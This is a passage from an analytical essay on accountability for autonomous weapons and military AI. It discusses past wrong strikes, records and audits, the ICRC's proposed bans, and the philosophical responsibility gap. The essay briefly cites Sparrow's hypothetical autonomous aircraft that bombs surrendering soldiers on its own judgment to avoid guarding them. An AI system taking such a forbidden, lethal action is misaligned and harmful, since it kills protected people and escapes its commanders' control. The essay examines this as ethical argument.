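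False information contributed to the Vincennes, Kunduz and Kabul attacks, and may have contributed to the one in Minab. Correct information was available in two of these cases, on a console aboard the Vincennes and on a no-strike list at Kunduz. Better software might have prevented both attacks, by showing on the ship's main screen that the aircraft was climbing and by comparing two sets of coordinates at Kunduz. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding altitude to the large screens. Investigations that lead to such changes can save lives even when nobody is punished.

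Restricted access mattered most in Kabul and Minab. In both cases, only people who worked for the government under criticism could read the military's files. Journalists could correct the military's account of the Kabul strike because they could reach the house, the relatives and a security camera. Outside investigators could not do the same in Minab, which was in enemy territory.

Access to the records would not have been enough in the Vincennes case. The senior officers had read good evidence and chose not to impose even a mild penalty. Perhaps they were right, since an honest mistake in battle does not have to end a career. But the decision was theirs alone, and the passengers' families had no way to challenge it. The Kunduz investigation was also internal, yet it led to 16 penalties, so an internal review does not always protect everyone involved.

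The payments had little to do with the quality of the records. The 1996 settlement provided $300,000 for each Iranian victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not, 25 to 50 times the payment for a death in Kunduz. The tapes had helped establish what happened, but Iran could also take the United States to an international court. The families in Kunduz had a 3,000-page report but no comparable way to press a claim.

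This evidence is too selective to reliably estimate how often records lead to accountability. People know about these attacks because many victims died at once, the target was an airliner, a hospital or a school, or reporters had time to investigate. A strike that killed one farmer in a remote valley may have left no file. In other cases, a commander may have read a record, disciplined an officer and fixed the problem without the public hearing about it. The 1,311 assessments are less selective than four famous attacks, but they include only claims that reached the Pentagon and files that it agreed or was forced to release.

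The sample is also too small to separate the effect of good records from that of powerful victims, foreign courts and press attention. A fairer test would start with a random sample of strikes, including those with no reported civilian deaths, and follow each from the decision to strike through to any investigation, penalty or payment. Only a military or an auditor with full access could do this, and the Pentagon has cut the resources for such work.

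## Can an audited process replace limits on the weapons themselves?

The Kabul and Vincennes cases showed that an armed force can have good evidence about a wrong strike and punish nobody. A government can respond by improving the process and attaching real consequences to it, by giving up weapons that no process could make acceptable, or by doing both. But a government that trusts its audits may see little reason to give up a useful weapon.

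### The case for relying on process

Human decisions under fire were opaque long before AI, and machines can record more than people remember, as the Vincennes tapes did. In a 2026 chapter from the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, an American defence institute, Filler denies that AI inherently leaves nobody accountable for a strike, and argues that if nobody is accountable, an institution has chosen this or carelessly allowed it. A rifle, like an AI system, has no intentions, and the person who uses it is accountable for the shot. Filler also notes that the Navy relieves a ship's captain after a negligent collision even if the captain was asleep at the time, because command includes responsibility for how the crew behaves.

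Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, argues that existing international law is sufficient in most cases because people control an autonomous weapon at four levels: political, procurement, technical and tactical. For the loitering munition, these people would be the ministers who decided to fight with such weapons, the reviewers who approved it, the engineers who built its signal library and the colonel who launched it. Hughes suggests only a modest legal change concerning weapons reviewers and sees little chance of states agreeing on more. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also relies on the military chain of command for accountability.

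A ban can also lead to more deaths. Filler argues that commanders who refuse a more precise and well-constrained system, and rely on a less discriminating human process, accept avoidable deaths to avoid blame themselves. If the munition would kill fewer bystanders than a crewed bomber, banning it would endanger the people the ban should protect.

Bans on autonomy are also hard to verify, as even Gubrud and Altmann, who support a ban, concede. A military can adopt audit rules without waiting for its rivals. But rivals can't easily check whether it keeps a promise to audit either, which weakens the verification argument for auditing.

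### The case for limits

Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots make the main case for limits on the weapons. They are not entirely independent of each other, since Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of several hundred organisations.

One objection to relying on records is that the log of a faulty strike may help engineers prevent another, but only after somebody has died. Human Rights Watch argues that withdrawing a system fielded too early is not a sufficient safeguard, and that developers should not improve systems by trying them out on people in war.

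The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that states banned certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995, before armies used them widely. With landmines, states began with restrictions and precautions and later banned anti-personnel mines outright. The comparison with mines is imperfect, because a mine can kill decades after a war, while the munition disarms itself within hours. Still, states tried rules on the careful use of mines, and many decided that those rules were not enough.

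Some weapons are also unlawful however well a force documents their use, and a complete record of an attack with one would mainly be evidence of the violation. The law prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC includes any autonomous weapon whose user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, and calls the use of such a weapon "tantamount to blind firing". It thinks this category would probably include weapons that keep learning after launch and complex swarms whose members interact in unexpected ways.

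Even for other autonomous weapons, the ICRC says that commanders must judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. A commander can do this for warships in an empty stretch of sea, but it is much harder when the targets are people, because a soldier who was a lawful target at launch may be wounded or surrendering an hour later.

The ICRC paper leaves accountability outside its scope. Its legal argument would therefore stand even if records always led investigators to the right person.

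Campaigners also hold that letting a machine select a person to kill is wrong even if it makes no mistakes. Stop Killer Robots rejects any weapon that "reduces a person to a data point for killing". In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch extends the concern to policing, where it expects such weapons to appear too. Filler agrees that dignity is one reason to keep the authority to kill with people, but notes the reply that saving lives may matter more. Artillery crews kill soldiers they never see, so campaigners have to explain why firing a shell at a map square respects the victims more than using a drone that recognises a uniform. They could answer that a person chose to attack that place at that moment. Better records of what happened can't resolve this moral disagreement.

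### The responsibility gap

Two philosophical papers make an argument for limits that does depend on accountability. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias describes an office elevator that learns from traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at considerable financial cost. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for normal use and the manufacturer for defects, because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do. But this elevator has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the wait. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

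Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots*. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human pilot who did this would be committing a war crime. The combined argument has five premises.

| Premise | Reason for it | What traceable authority contributes |
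|---|---|---|
| People deserve blame only for what they could control. | They must know the relevant facts and have a real choice. | It shows how much control each person had, but cannot create control. |
| In a just war, somebody must be able to answer fairly for the deaths. | Anything less treats the enemy "like vermin". | It helps to meet this demand by naming people in advance. |
| The programmers cannot fairly answer. | They disclosed the weapon's limits, or it learned something they could not predict. | It shows what they knew and whether they disclosed it. |
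| The commander cannot fairly answer. | Orders influence an autonomous weapon but do not determine its choices. | It shows which risks the commander knew about and accepted. |
| The machine cannot answer. | Nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. | Nothing |

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias thought society could not realistically do without learning machines and would have to change its moral practice and laws.

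Traceable authority is most useful against the premise that commanders can't fairly be held responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Sparrow agrees that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, because the officer accepted that risk. He says that existing autonomous weapons are still similar. If a colonel read a test report warning that a munition's library confused two radars and launched it anyway, the colonel can't blame the machine.

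*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. It is odd to suppose that a machine could choose freely enough to excuse its commander but not enough to be responsible itself. Sparrow answers that child soldiers are in this position, since they make real choices but are too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison may support Sparrow's argument less than intended, because when a child soldier kills a civilian, most people would blame the adults who sent the child to fight. By the same reasoning, a commander who launches a weapon that nobody can predict is to blame for launching it.

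### When nobody could have foreseen the strike

Suppose the munition passes every test, the lawyers review it carefully, and the colonel sets tight limits. It then dives on an ambulance whose faulty radio emits a signal matching a listed radar. The complete record shows that nobody did anything wrong. The premise about control still holds here, because the colonel could not have known about the radio and punishing the colonel would be unfair.

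Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of an office. Such an agreement could justify removing an officer from command, but prison would be much harder to justify. Filler's example of the sleeping captain doesn't fully support the proposal either, because the collision involved negligence and the Navy can ask why the captain's crew was careless, whereas nobody was careless in the ambulance case.

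The law on command responsibility has a similar limit. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) recommends it as a key mechanism for holding commanders accountable when they deploy a weapon with foreseeable defects, but says the doctrine assumes control over human subordinates and fits autonomous weapons badly. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a system working at machine speed may give no warning before it causes harm, so a court could not easily find that the commander should have known.

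After the first ambulance is hit, however, the log serves as a warning. If the force launches the same version of the weapon again and it hits another ambulance, the commander can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen it. Good records can therefore narrow the responsibility gap over time, but only after somebody has been harmed.

A state can owe reparation even when no individual is to blame. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that the state's responsibility can rest on the decision to authorise the weapon, because the people who made that decision act for the state. But it adds that a state could hold all the evidence needed to establish that responsibility and disclose none of it at home.

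The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps in responsibility: nobody deserves the blame, nobody can explain the action morally, no institution can explain it to the public, or nobody was in a position to prevent it. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, tries to address the first and third gaps by producing the evidence needed to assign blame and explain actions to the public. In the ambulance case, such evidence could be used to explain the strike to the family, but it could not provide someone who deserves the blame.

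Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in any war, but objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. How often nobody can be held responsible is partly an empirical question. Suppose a weapon makes ten wrong strikes and the records are good enough to investigate all of them. If investigators trace nine to an expired order, a hidden test result or a skipped check, the remaining one looks like an ordinary accident. If they can trace only two, there is usually nobody to blame when the weapon goes wrong. A munition with a fixed signal library should produce few wrong strikes that nobody can be blamed for, while one that keeps learning in flight could produce many.

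The responsibility gap therefore supports a ban on unpredictable weapons better than a ban on all autonomous ones. The ICRC uses the law on indiscriminate weapons to argue for nearly the same ban. Filler opposes a general prohibition of military AI, but also holds that it is neither lawful nor ethical to use a system that people can't reliably understand in the context where they deploy it.

### Blaming the nearest human

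An institution that can't find a culprit may blame whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may likewise absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the institution behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, and the operators reasonably took it to mean that the valve had closed. Many accounts still blamed operator error.

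The commander who approved the strike on the house could easily end up in the same position. The strike would look like one person's failure if the log included the commander's name and the eighty seconds but left out the number of nominations waiting and the decision to put the report of children under a tab. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on robot swarms in emergencies, similarly describes an operator who is blamed for approving a medical priority with no way to check it. Filler warns that senior leaders may claim they lacked knowledge or control, which pushes accountability down to operators.

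Defenders of process can reply that a fuller record protects the operator. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a check for software teams that an armed force could adopt before any incident. The check is whether the responsible person has the authority to stop the action, the relevant information, the tools to change the outcome and enough time. If not, the organisation should move the responsibility to whoever has that control. In the case of the house, that could be the general who set the pace and the official who accepted the display. The paper says it has no strong evidence for the practice, and in a military the general may also decide what the log contains.

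### Audits that reassure without checking

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power described how, as audits spread from company accounts to hospitals and universities, auditors increasingly checked whether an organisation had a system of controls and spent less effort examining the work itself. Organisations learned to produce whatever auditors could check. Power argued that an audit could become a ritual that comforts the public while revealing little.

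A military audit could fail in the same way. Auditors might confirm that all 17,000 strikes in a campaign had a signed order, an approved software version and a stated reason, and announce full compliance. If every reason is "valid military target" and nobody visits a strike site, the audit would provide very little information about who died. Strong cryptography could make this worse, because people may trust a sealed record more without asking whether it was true when written.

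The answer to Power's criticism is to design audits that a force can fail. Auditors could plant false nominations, visit sites chosen at random and suspend software that performs badly. Publishing how often they find serious problems would also help. An auditor who has reviewed fifty systems and restricted none probably lacks authority or isn't looking hard enough, although it is possible that all the systems were excellent.

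Limits on weapons can become formalities too. An official might ask a manufacturer whether a weapon allows "meaningful human control" and accept a yes without checking. A ban on certain types of target is somewhat harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, because an engineer can inspect a munition's signal library. This check works less well for a neural network, because engineers can't read its target profiles directly.

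### Prohibit some uses and audit the rest

Most of the organisations that want prohibitions also want audits. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep treaty language on traceable and explainable weapons and to add a ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC (2026) describes a "two-tier" approach that would prohibit weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the rest. States have so far agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, and its legal status is unsettled, according to Løvold. The table shows how the ICRC's rules and an audit could work together.

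| Use | Rule under the ICRC's proposals | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that rewrites its own target profiles after launch | Ban | Whether the approved software can change itself |
| A drone that attacks people who match a profile | Ban | Whether any target profile represents a person |
| A munition that attacks civilian trucks an army is temporarily using | Not allowed, because the trucks are military only through their use | Whether the library contains only permitted types of target |
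| A munition that attacks warships in an empty stretch of sea | Allowed, with limits on time and area and effective human supervision | The order, the software version, the area and the supervision |

The loitering munition case shows what limits on weapons would add to a record. The ICRC would permit attacks on this type of target, an air-defence radar, but only where no civilians are present and a person can intervene in time. The colonel let the munition attack beside a road for up to fifteen minutes after losing contact, so these limits would have forbidden the order. They would have prevented the explosion beside the bus, which the record only helps an investigator explain. They would also have left the radar working for the 07:30 air raid, and aircrews could have died as a result.

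Limits also depend on audits, since without records nobody could tell whether the force had stayed within the box or changed the library. Clear limits make audits easier, because checking whether a weapon contains a profile of a person is much simpler than judging whether a commander thought carefully enough before sending it to attack people.

### What supporters of the combined approach still dispute

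The largest dispute is over autonomous attacks on people. The Geneva draft dated July 2026 did not ban these attacks, and the ICRC said this omission significantly undermined the draft's effectiveness. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such attacks would not create a significant risk of violations. It also worries that police will use the weapons and that armed groups will acquire them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) also raises concerns about algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. Stop Killer Robots (2026) wants states to take up the ban once negotiations begin.

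A military might answer with the example of a gun guarding a fenced strip of land that all civilians have left. Anyone who approaches is very probably an enemy soldier, but the gun would still have to recognise a soldier trying to surrender. The proposed ban would also permit an autonomous attack on a tank with four people inside. This makes sense legally, since a tank's status is more stable than a soldier's, but it fits less well with the view that a machine should never choose whom to kill.

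The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An earlier draft included this limit, but the July text did not. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The limit would hinder a force that wants to attack supply trucks, because armies often use civilian vehicles.

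Supporters also disagree about how much human control is enough. Some states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", while others prefer "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch says the description matters more than the term. The munition that loses its radio link is a good test of what these terms mean. Filler would say that the colonel controlled it by setting its limits beforehand. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) holds that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. A campaigner could reasonably deny that anyone had such control during the last eleven minutes.

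The software that nominated the house falls outside the ICRC's proposed rules because a person approved the strike. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put in place safeguards such as traceability and a pace of work that people can handle. A force would then have to show that its process worked before using the software. The disagreement would be over who judges that, since a military that certified itself could end the moratorium whenever it liked.
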